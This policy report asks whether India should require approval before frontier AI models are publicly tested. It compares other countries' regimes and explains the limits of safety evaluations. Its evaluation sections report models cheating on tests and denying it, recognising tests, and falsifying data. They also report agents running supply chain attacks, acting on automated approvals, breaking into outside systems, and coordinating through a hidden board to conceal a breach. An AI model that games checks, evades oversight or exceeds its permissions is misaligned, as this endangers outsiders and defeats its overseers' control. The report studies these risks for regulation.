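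The tests have little legal effect, as the Fable 5 case shows. The institute had helped examine the model's safeguards, but this didn't protect Anthropic from the American order. British customers lost the model along with everyone else, and the institute could not have kept it available to them.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but by September 2026 its government had not introduced a bill. Some existing British laws do apply to AI. Under the Online Safety Act, for instance, a court can restrict access to some online services, which can include chatbots, if they break the Act's rules on harmful content. But a court can't use that power against a model merely because it is good at hacking.

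India's Institute has the same legal weakness as the British one and fewer advantages in overcoming it. The UK started early, paid for a large technical team and has Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. India's main attraction for developers is its large number of users.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the AI industry and imposes duties on companies, and it applies to foreign companies whose services affect people in South Korea.

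South Korea's safety duties cover models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set by decree. A model must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Few models, and perhaps none at first, would meet all these conditions.

The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for dealing with safety incidents. It submits the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The duties begin before release, but the company doesn't need the ministry's approval to go ahead. South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within a government-funded research institute. The Act gives the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis, which the British and Indian institutes lack.

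Other parts of the Act will matter more to most companies. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI and label its output. Extra duties apply to "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy and hiring, and a company can ask the ministry whether its product falls into this category. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative whom officials can contact. A similar requirement would help India with some of its difficulties in enforcing rules against developers abroad.

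The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars. A large developer could treat that as a minor cost. In the EU, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is at least 15 million euros, several hundred times as high.

These fines are mostly on hold because the government announced a grace period of at least a year to let companies prepare. The ministry said it would limit investigations to serious cases during this period. Normal enforcement can therefore begin no earlier than late January 2027. The Act has barely been enforced, so it is too soon to know whether it makes companies test more carefully.

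### How India compares

The table covers general-purpose models and leaves out special rules such as those for medical devices. The United States row covers only federal measures.

| | Trigger | Who tests | Veto before release? | Limited public previews covered? | Power to stop a model later | Legal basis of the responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | None | The developer, if it chooses | No | No testing duty; rules on output and data can apply | Blocking under section 69A, on limited grounds | MeitY acts under the IT Act; the AIGEG and the Institute have no statute |
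| China | Offering a chatbot or similar service to the public | The developer, then the CAC or its contractors | Yes, in practice | Yes | Suspension | Rules issued by the CAC and other agencies |
| EU | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | The developer; the Commission can also test | No | Yes, if the preview supplies the model commercially, even for free | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | AI Act |
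| US | The NSA's assessment of hacking abilities | The developer, and government testers by agreement | No formal veto | Yes, but voluntary | Export controls, as in June 2026 | CAISI has no power to compel; Commerce probably used the 2018 export control law |
| UK | None in law | The developer, and the AI Security Institute by agreement | No | Only if the developer agrees | No general power over dangerous models | Part of a government department; no statute |
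| South Korea | At least 10^26 operations, plus conditions on technology and risk | The developer, which reports to the ministry | No | Probably, since the duties cover a model's whole life | Orders to stop or correct violations | AI Basic Act |

India lets companies release models without approval, as is common, since only China routinely requires it. But India is unusual in having neither a legal duty to test frontier models nor a government body that tests them. The UK has no such duty either, but it does have a government body that tests models. The EU and South Korea let developers release models without permission but require them to assess the risks. India could therefore close much of the gap without introducing prior approval, by requiring tests, getting its Institute running, or both.

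The thresholds would affect Indian and foreign developers differently. If a startup in Bengaluru trained a modest model for the Hindi and English chatbot and opened a preview to 50,000 people in each of the six places, its model would probably be far below the thresholds in the EU and South Korea. Only China would require the startup to complete tests before opening the preview. If India adopted a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, it would mostly regulate American and Chinese companies, at least at first. That would protect startups from the burden the government is worried about, but Indian officials would have to get information from companies whose engineers and computers are abroad.

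Indian users already benefit from some foreign testing because developers usually offer the same model in many countries. If CAISI persuades a company to fix a dangerous fault, the fix should also protect a bank in Mumbai. But American and British testers have little reason to check whether an agent can trick someone into approving a payment through India's mobile payment system. They also don't have to share their results with India.

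The US testing framework rests on an executive order, but the order that took Anthropic's models off the market probably relied on an Act of Congress written for a different purpose. The officials who told NDTV that the United States had acted through executive powers, which India could not do, were therefore only partly right. India could not easily copy that method even with a similar law, because export controls work best for the country where the developers are. India mostly imports its frontier models, so it would need a power over what foreign companies offer to people in India.

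Because India depends on imported models, another government can also cut off Indian users' access to them. The June order covered all foreign nationals, so it applied to every Indian customer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company in Pune that had built its customer service on Fable 5 would have lost the model for 19 days, and no Indian authority could have examined the evidence or restored access.

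## Can pre-release tests show that a model is safe enough?

Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that it is safe. A model that breaks into a simulated company network has some ability to attack networks. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have had too little time, or have recognised the test and behaved differently. An authority that relies on tests will usually approve a model because the testers found nothing alarming, so it needs to know how thorough the testing was.

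### What evaluators measure and what access they need

Evaluators measure a model's dangerous capabilities, the strength of its safeguards, and its conduct when it works as an agent.

To measure capabilities, testers need a version of the model with few or no safeguards, which CAISI often gets. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from one such test, Zero Energy, which simulates the well-protected network of a fictional research company. The models started without login details and had to take control of the company's research systems, and AISI had not planted a way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took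 about 15 hours and cost $168.

These results have limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had no security staff to respond to an attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The results are still good evidence of a large increase in capability, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test.

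AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A test named in law could therefore be out of date before anyone used it. AISI has also found that letting agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear, so a regulator that pays only for short runs may underestimate a model.

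To test safeguards, evaluators need the product as customers will get it, including any filters that work alongside the model. By December 2025, AISI's testers had found ways round the safeguards of every system they had tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase.

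This kind of test measures how much effort an attack takes, but the regulator still has to decide how much is enough. An attack that takes an expert several hours will deter a casual attacker but not a criminal gang. Once one expert has found a universal jailbreak, other people may be able to copy it in minutes.

A model's conduct is the hardest to test, because evaluators need realistic tasks, long runs and, ideally, a view of the model's written reasoning. An ordinary pre-release evaluation also can't establish whether models are learning to evade the developer's monitoring, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

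METR had fairly good access by current standards. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. An Indian authority that accepted outside evaluations as evidence would need to know whether the developer could approve or block what the evaluator published.

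### Why one model got three different scores

METR's main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it found hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends heavily on how it scores attempts that involve cheating.

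| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without a shortcut. Counting them as successes probably overestimates it, because many shortcuts exist only in the test. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a very capable model.

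If an Indian rule required approval for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but covered under the other two. Even the exemption would be uncertain, because the usual method's confidence interval extends to 40 hours. The developer and the regulator could therefore agree on what happened in the test but disagree about whether the law applied.

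METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on long-term trends and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This approach was sensible, but it meant that the evaluation relied partly on the developer's own evidence.

Other evaluators have the same problem. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat in some hacking tests, by going outside the task or breaking its rules. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). These are minimum figures, because AISI's detection software can miss cases. In the United States, CAISI has also found cheating in its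 tests of agents.

When asked whether they had cheated, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI's staff therefore read through the records of test runs before publishing results, and they believe that no successful cheating has inflated their published scores. AISI worries that faster releases will leave evaluators too little time for this review. A deadline for approving models would add to the time pressure.

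### How GPT-6 Astra behaved when a task was difficult

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI also tested whether the model would attack outsiders to finish a task. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Everything was simulated, with other AI models producing the responses that real systems would have given. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

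In a supply chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, contains different figures. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, when the instructions did not mention whether it could use the internet. When AISI explicitly ruled out internet access, this fell to 2 runs in 500. The 12 and 29.2 per cent figures probably come from different sets of runs or ways of counting. A regulator would have to check this before comparing them with another developer's results.

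Clearer instructions reduced the problem by about 97 per cent in this test. That is encouraging, but many customers will write worse instructions than AISI's. The remaining failures are also easy to miss. If a model misbehaves in 0.4 per cent of runs, an evaluator who does 100 runs has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

Astra tried to ask for permission 81 per cent of the time, but in 27 per cent of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Its reasoning sometimes showed that it had recognised them as automated. Indian officials have raised the idea of requiring a person to approve an agent's sensitive actions. Such a rule would work only if the software blocked the action until a real person answered.

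Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real targets. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking real actions, so people outside the test would have little protection from a model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation.

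### When a model knows it is in a test

The opposite error is also possible, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a measured rate about 200 times lower.

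However, Apollo found mentions of being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 41.1 per cent of samples, up from 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. The rate was 50.6 per cent at Astra's highest setting. Apollo could not compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to that model's reasoning. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was well behaved.

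These percentages count only what a model writes down, so they may miss cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it. More convincing tests could help, but they are difficult to build. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the organisation running the test and one of the operators.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and found its open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. An official with a clean test report would have trouble telling whether a model was safer or just better at recognising tests. Records of how the model behaved during months of use by the developer's own staff would help, but the official would have to get them from the developer.

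### How tests themselves harmed outsiders

When OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of them coordinated through a hidden message board and worked to conceal what they had done, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Axios reports that safeguards on American frontier models hindered Hugging Face's attempt to analyse the attack, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

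Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found three break-ins of its own. It blamed the mistaken internet access on a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helped with the tests. The earliest break-in dated from April, so Anthropic seems to have missed it for about three months. A duty to report incidents would not have helped during that time, because Anthropic could not have reported a break-in it hadn't noticed.

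Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If incidents occurred at random at that rate, an evaluator who did 500 runs would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. The risk was probably concentrated in the tests with the wrong settings, so checking those settings would have been a better use of time than doing more runs.

Government testers can make similar mistakes. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test in late July in which agents had open internet access and no filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for accepting it. A project maintainer rejected the code, and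 AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks agents could attack and some they could not, but did not explain what agents could do on the open internet. Faults in some tasks also led agents to infer that no permitted solution existed. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the test within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI now plans to monitor tests as they happen, restrict internet access and check that each task has a permitted solution.

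A rule that began with public use would not have covered AISI's tests or the developers' own. Requiring developers to test more could even increase the danger if the law didn't also require them to isolate and monitor the tests. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI now accepts that a model with Astra's hacking ability needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

Most frontier developers run their tests abroad, where India would have trouble enforcing such requirements, but the victims of a test can be in any country. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. Help Net Security lists the case among incidents that happened during testing. The same could happen to an Indian ministry even if the developer had never offered the model in India.

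### What CERT-In can test

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is not yet operating, so the government's most relevant facility is an "AI war room" at CERT-In. Its staff use isolated test environments to try out models and look for vulnerabilities, according to Aryan (2026) in *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models*. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said in July that these models had 60 to 70 per cent of the capability of frontier models such as Mythos and GPT-5.6. He described the work as a "dry run" for when India gets access to the frontier models.

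Krishnan did not explain how the 60 to 70 per cent was measured, and a single percentage can be misleading. A model that scores two-thirds as well as a frontier model on ordinary coding questions may never complete a long attack, because it has to get every stage right. If an attack has ten stages, a model that succeeds at each stage 95 per cent of the time will complete about 60 per cent of its attempts, while one that succeeds at each stage 65 per cent of the time will complete just over 1 per cent.

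The Zero Energy results show a similar jump between real models. An agency that had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have seriously underestimated what later models could do. Krishnan named GPT-5.6 as an example of the frontier in July, so unless CERT-In has replaced its models, they would now be even further behind.

A dry run is still useful for defence. CERT-In's staff can practise containing an agent, and a weaker model may find flaws in government software that they can fix immediately. They would learn much less about whether a particular frontier model is safe to release, because testing that requires access to the model.

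India had such access only briefly. Anthropic gave Mythos to CERT-In and a few other government bodies, including the agencies responsible for cybercrime and for protecting critical infrastructure. The US restrictions in June then cut them off, which can happen midway through an evaluation when testing depends on another government's permission. On 13 July, nearly two weeks after Anthropic said it had restored its models worldwide, Krishnan was still negotiating to get India's access back.

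Krishnan also wants sensitive work done on the government's own premises, which is difficult with models that run only on the developer's computers. Officials could instead use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In AISI's hacking tests, two leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had narrowed since 2025, but AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in capability. Open-weight models are probably the best practice material for an agency without reliable access to the most capable models.

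India also has a shortage of independent testers. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, says India lacks the people and laboratories to reproduce failures like the Hugging Face breach on models that Indian banks and ministries already buy (Shinde, 2026, *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test*). Access to Mythos alone would not solve this, because somebody has to design the tests and interpret the results.

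### Testing for Indian languages and conditions

Srinivas Padmanabhuni, who works in AI testing, told Shinde that tests should account for India's languages and regional accents, and for differences in gender, caste, religion and income. For example, before a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants, a tester could check whether it prefers some castes over others. The tester could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in surnames associated with particular castes, though an American evaluator might not know which surnames to use.

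Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. Ayush reports that he also said none of the scientific models used benchmarks developed independently in India. If he is right, a regulator that wanted to set a pass mark for Indian conditions would first have to commission the test.

Testers could start by translating an English test, but a literal translation can turn a threat into nonsense or differ from how people write. Many Indians type Hindi in the Latin alphabet and mix it with English, so a safeguard that works on formal Hindi may miss the same request in a text message. Native speakers would have to write some of the questions and check the answers. If AI software marked the answers, native speakers would also have to check the software, because it might miss a dangerous answer in Santali.

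A well-funded institute could test a model's safeguards in all 22 languages listed in India's Constitution for a few major releases a year, but not for a preview that changes every week. If a model gives a harmful answer to 10 per cent of dangerous requests in some language, a tester needs about 860 questions to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. Covering all 22 languages would therefore take about 19,000 answers for each version of the model. The institute could test each version in Hindi and a few other widely spoken languages, and test the rest less often, but speakers of the less-tested languages would then have weaker evidence that the safeguards work for them.

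## Should India require approval before a frontier model is tested with the public?

The case for approval is strongest when a model could do severe, irreversible harm and people who want to misuse it can't get it elsewhere. Most frontier models offered in India don't meet the second condition, because their developers also release them abroad. The Indian experts quoted below all accept some binding rules, but they disagree about whether the rules should apply to models or to their uses, and about whether India should be able to test models before it regulates them.

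### A regulator that can delay a release

Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured told Shinde that frontier and high-risk AI needs an independent regulator "with actual teeth". The regulator could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay an unsafe release, while less risky products would stay under voluntary standards. He thinks industry bodies can agree on benchmarks and red-teaming methods, but without legal authority they are mostly forums for coordination. A company that has spent a year on a model is unlikely to give up its launch because competitors ask it to.

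Padmanabhuni's remarks don't settle whether companies would have to wait for the regulator's consent or could launch unless it objected.

Chetan Mangalwedhe of TalentiFi-X would set up a testing laboratory first, arguing that "law should follow a body that can actually test." Because India mostly uses models from abroad, he would keep rules for the models voluntary but set binding rules for companies that use AI for hiring, credit, insurance or public services. He would reconsider if an Indian lab trained a model at frontier scale, or if a system in use caused systemic harm in a field such as health or critical infrastructure.

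His second exception is a weakness because it applies only after the harm that approval is meant to prevent. But he is right that a law can't immediately produce testers. Parliament could pass the law now and delay the approval requirement until an office is ready to handle applications. The data protection law also took effect in stages.

### New offences, or rules for each industry

NS Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that India needs "a robust AI law soon", but that it should also enable businesses. She wants the law to set out what AI development and use is allowed, define AI-related crimes and strengthen privacy protections against misuse. A company could then know its duties in advance and launch without waiting for approval. The duties would also apply to people who aren't intermediaries under the present law.

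The offences would be hard to draft. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a developer released an "unsafe" model if experts disagreed about its tests, but could more easily prove that the developer skipped a required test or lied about the result. Nappinai's proposal would therefore probably work best alongside a testing duty, which would give the courts a specific requirement to enforce.

Kazim Rizvi of The Dialogue prefers to let industry regulators act first, which he says gives startups room to experiment and people a clear way to complain about an AI system's decision. Where regulators find gaps, he wants further rules as soon as possible. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* similarly say that voluntary measures could supply the evidence for later binding rules, and call for India's risk framework to be based on real evidence of harm.

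Waiting for evidence is riskier when harms are rare and severe. If a model can help someone shut down a power grid, there may be no evidence of the harm until the first attack. The committee recognised the risk of losing control of AI and suggested automatic circuit breakers where people are too slow to intervene. But a general-purpose assistant offered directly to the public has no industry regulator to require them.

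Customers can also put pressure on developers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that hospitals, banks and ministries should ask who checked a system, who could have stopped it and who is responsible for the outcome. Developers with good answers would then sell more, and the law would be needed only if buyers didn't ask. This safeguard is much better suited to business sales than to public testing, because a large bank can insist on answers before signing a contract, while a student who joins a free preview can't.

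### Compulsory reports without a veto

Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026), writing for the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, propose requiring a national security impact report for every model developed in India or imported. India has crowded cities and limited rural health care, and they worry that AI could help terrorists design pathogens without crossing a border. They also want the National Security Council to have a unit that watches for extreme threats from AI. Their summary of recommendations doesn't mention a power to block a model after a bad report.

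Such reports could help even without a veto. If one showed that a model could break into a common type of banking software, CERT-In could warn the banks before launch.

However, "all models" would include a Marathi spellchecker and a program that predicts onion prices. Officials would receive thousands of reports about harmless models and could easily miss an important one. A reporting threshold would fix most of this, but a developer could still send an alarming report and lawfully launch the model the next day. A notice period of two or three weeks would at least give banks and hospitals time to prepare.

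### What researchers have proposed since 2023

Most serious proposals to license frontier AI date from 2023. In May that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In July the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, with licences as one way to enforce the standards.

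A later paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), looks more closely at how a licence would operate, borrowing from American regulation of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. Under its proposal, developers would have to present a safety case before starting development. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is acceptably safe to release. The paper also argues that a formal licensing procedure protects developers by giving them a way to contest a decision. It concerns the US constitution, but an Indian developer facing a hostile ministry would need the same protection.

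The aircraft comparison has a weakness. The American regulator approves a design and then separately lets the manufacturer copy it. A chatbot in public testing may change every week, so people could soon be using a different version from the one approved.

American medical device rules offer a partial solution. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains that the maker of an adaptive AI device can agree in advance with the Food and Drug Administration which changes it may make and which would trigger a new review. But the paper warns that the agency's checks are weaker after a device goes on sale, when the agency relies heavily on manufacturers' own reports. Recalls suggest that the first review misses some problems. A country that introduces approval therefore still needs a way to stop a model after approving it.

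*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing regulation in stages. Developers would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As the risks grew, they might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually get approval for particular runs, much as companies do for rocket launches. The paper says the extra work would be small, because companies already assess risks before such an expensive project. India could copy the first stage, but few if any frontier training runs take place there, so it would have to require notice of foreign runs as a condition of selling the finished model to Indians.

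### How much harm approval would prevent

Supporters of approval mainly argue that some harm is irreversible. If an agent makes wrong payments, the authorities can suspend it and banks can recover some of the money, but suspending a model after it has helped someone release a pathogen achieves very little.

For India there is a further question, which is whether the danger depends on the model being available in India. Suppose the government can already suspend a model, and is deciding whether to add prior approval. The additional share of the harm that approval would prevent is roughly

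d × g × (1 − s)

where d is the chance that a review detects the danger and blocks the model, g is the share of the risk to India that depends on the model being available in India, and s is the share of the harm that a later suspension would prevent anyway. The values below are invented, and assume that a review would catch three dangerous models in ten.

| Danger | g | s | Additional harm prevented by approval |
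|---|---|---|---|
| An agent makes wrong payments from its users' accounts | 1 | 0.8 | 6% |
| A model sold worldwide helps someone destroy a bank's records | 0.1 | 0 | 3% |
| A model available only in India helps someone do the same | 1 | 0 | 30% |

Approval is ten times as useful in the last row as in the second, although the model and the damage are the same. Keeping a model from Indian users does little to stop an attacker in another country who already has it. An Indian veto works much better against harm to the users themselves, but so does suspending the model.

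This supports Mangalwedhe's exception for an Indian lab that trains a frontier model, because India might then be the first place anyone could use it. It also means an Indian refusal would achieve more if other governments refused the same model.

Approval could still be worthwhile for foreign models. If an attack would cost 1 trillion rupees and a particular model carried a 1 per cent chance of causing it, preventing 3 per cent of that risk would be worth 300 million rupees, which could easily exceed the cost of a review. But the benefit depends heavily on d, and tests can miss a great deal. If reviewers caught one dangerous model in twenty instead of three in ten, approval would prevent only a sixth as much risk.

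### What a 60-day review would cost

Companies often object that approval takes too long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests of language models into one score. The leading model changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for 49 days.

If India took 60 days to review each model, starting from its launch abroad, the typical leading model would be overtaken 11 days before Indians could use it. How long models stay in the lead varies a lot, though. Going by the release dates in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's o1 held the record for 104 days and the next record holder, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for only 16.

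This sounds worse than it is, because new models now take the lead often but by small margins. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compare an 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The table uses these figures to show how far behind Indian users would be.

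| Review time | Compared with the median lead | Points behind the frontier | Share of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19 days shorter | 1.2 | 14% |
| 60 days | 11 days longer | 2.3 | 29% |
| 90 days | 41 days longer | 3.5 | 43% |
| 180 days | 131 days longer | 6.9 | 86% |

A 60-day wait would annoy most users, though a student writing an essay would hardly notice the difference. A six-month wait, which one consultancy gives as the upper end for a full filing in China, would leave users almost a whole model generation behind.

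However, an average score can hide a large jump in one ability, and the wait could then be dangerous. If a new model is much better at finding security holes, criminals abroad could use it against Indian banks for two months before the banks could use it to find the holes themselves. An approval rule could reduce this problem by giving security teams access before the public.

The calculation assumes that the review takes 60 days and starts at launch. If the developer submitted the model 30 days before launch, Indians would wait 30 days, and if it submitted 60 days before, they might not wait at all. But developers often change a model until shortly before release, so an early review may examine a different version from the one the public gets. A developer could also decide that India isn't worth the paperwork and never release the model there.

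The 60-day wait could also have a benefit that isn't in the table. Indian officials could learn from what goes wrong while people in other countries use the model. This would take little effort from India, but it wouldn't work if every country waited.

The office's workload depends mostly on how many versions it has to review. If it reviewed only record-setting models, it would get about seven a year and usually have one or two under review. If six developers each submitted a new version every month, it would get 72 a year and have about 12 under review at any time. An office that planned for the first workload would soon miss its deadlines if it got the second.

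### Small developers and models from abroad

Small companies can suffer from rules that barely affect large ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that small startups might give up on launching a product if they can't manage even a basic audit. A startup with ten staff who each cost 200,000 rupees a month would spend 4 million rupees on salaries during a 60-day wait, before it had any users. A large company could keep earning from its previous model while it waited.

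A high threshold would exempt most startups that train their own models, but it wouldn't help those that build on someone else's. A company in Pune that makes a travel assistant using a foreign model would have to wait for a new version to be approved, while a competitor in Singapore could use it on the first day. Mangalwedhe similarly worries that a blanket AI law could burden startups and the Indian technology offices of foreign companies.

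Waslekar and colleagues argue that India can use the size of its market to negotiate compliance from foreign developers. This should work with developers that want Indian subscribers, but it won't work with those that post their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) online and earn nothing from India.

Open-weight models also limit how long a refusal can help. Edwards and Emberson found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models on average. If India refused a closed model because of a dangerous ability, people might be able to download an open-weight model with a similar ability about four months later. The gap for that ability could be longer or shorter, because the four-month average is based on a general index that doesn't track any one danger.

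Four months could still be valuable if banks and software companies used the time to fix the vulnerabilities. Otherwise, the refusal would mostly postpone the problem.

### How a government could misuse the power

The power to approve models is tempting to misuse because an official can block a model by delaying the decision, without ever refusing. Suppose a chatbot awaiting approval gives embarrassing answers about a minister two months before an election. The official could ask for another test, then for a clearer version of the report, and the election would be over before the company got a decision. It would be hard to prove that the delay was political, because an overworked office would cause similar delays.

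Approval tests can become political over time. In China, regulators check whether chatbots give acceptable answers about the country's political system. India has reason to take this risk seriously, since its 2024 permission rule followed a chatbot's answer about the prime minister.

A power to suspend models can also be abused, as the secret American order against Anthropic showed, but a suspension attracts much more attention than an application left undecided. Users notice that the product has gone, journalists ask why, and the company can challenge the order in court.

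*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests safeguards for a related system, in which a coordinating body would collect reports on frontier AI. They include limits on what the state may use the information for, oversight boards, and sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless legislators renew it. The paper also suggests cooling-off periods for officials who move between the regulator and industry, because large companies could capture the regulator and use it against smaller competitors.

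The most useful safeguard in an Indian approval law would probably be a short list of permitted grounds for refusal. If the law allowed refusal only for dangers such as cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons and loss of control, a ministry couldn't openly reject a chatbot for insulting a politician. It could still invent a cybersecurity concern, so the company would need to see the evidence and have someone independent hear its case.

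### Three designs applied to three cases

The designs below differ in what happens before the public gets access. Under prior approval, a developer waits up to 60 days for a decision. Under mandatory testing with notice, the developer runs the tests the law requires and files the results 14 days before launch, but the authority can't stop the launch. Under the last design, the developer files nothing in advance but must assess risks and report incidents, and the authority can suspend the model.

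These designs can also be combined. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses how ready countries are for AI risks, treats approval as one part of controlling deployment. Other parts include legally required safeguards, arrangements for withdrawing a model, and a record of past interventions.

| Case | Prior approval | Mandatory test with notice | Duties with a power to suspend |
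|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign agent offered to a million Indians | Nobody in India gets it without approval; the developer may skip India | Officials see the results and can warn banks, but the launch goes ahead | Users are exposed until officials notice a problem and act |
| Indian startup's small language model | Costly if covered; no effect if below the threshold | One round of tests and a short wait | Cheapest, with costs mainly if something goes wrong |
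| Open weights posted abroad | The developer has no reason to apply | The developer has no reason to file | Officials can act against Indian services that use the model, but can't recall copies |

The choice matters most for the agent. Suppose it makes a serious payment error for one user in 10,000 each week. With a million users, that is 100 people a week. If officials take three weeks to notice and suspend it, 300 people will have been affected.

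Prior approval would probably not have found this fault. If each user gives the agent 20 tasks a week, the fault appears once in 200,000 tasks, and a reviewer who tried 1,000 tasks would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing it. Limiting the number of users at first would help more. If the developer had to start with 10,000 people, the fault would affect about one of them a week, and the developer would have a chance to fix the agent before letting in the rest.

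A user limit is much less useful if the agent is good at hacking, since one criminal among the first 10,000 users is enough to cause harm. Tests before launch are better at finding hacking ability. If the law required only testing and notice, officials would learn the results but could not stop the launch. They could stop it only if the law required prior approval or let them suspend a model before launch.

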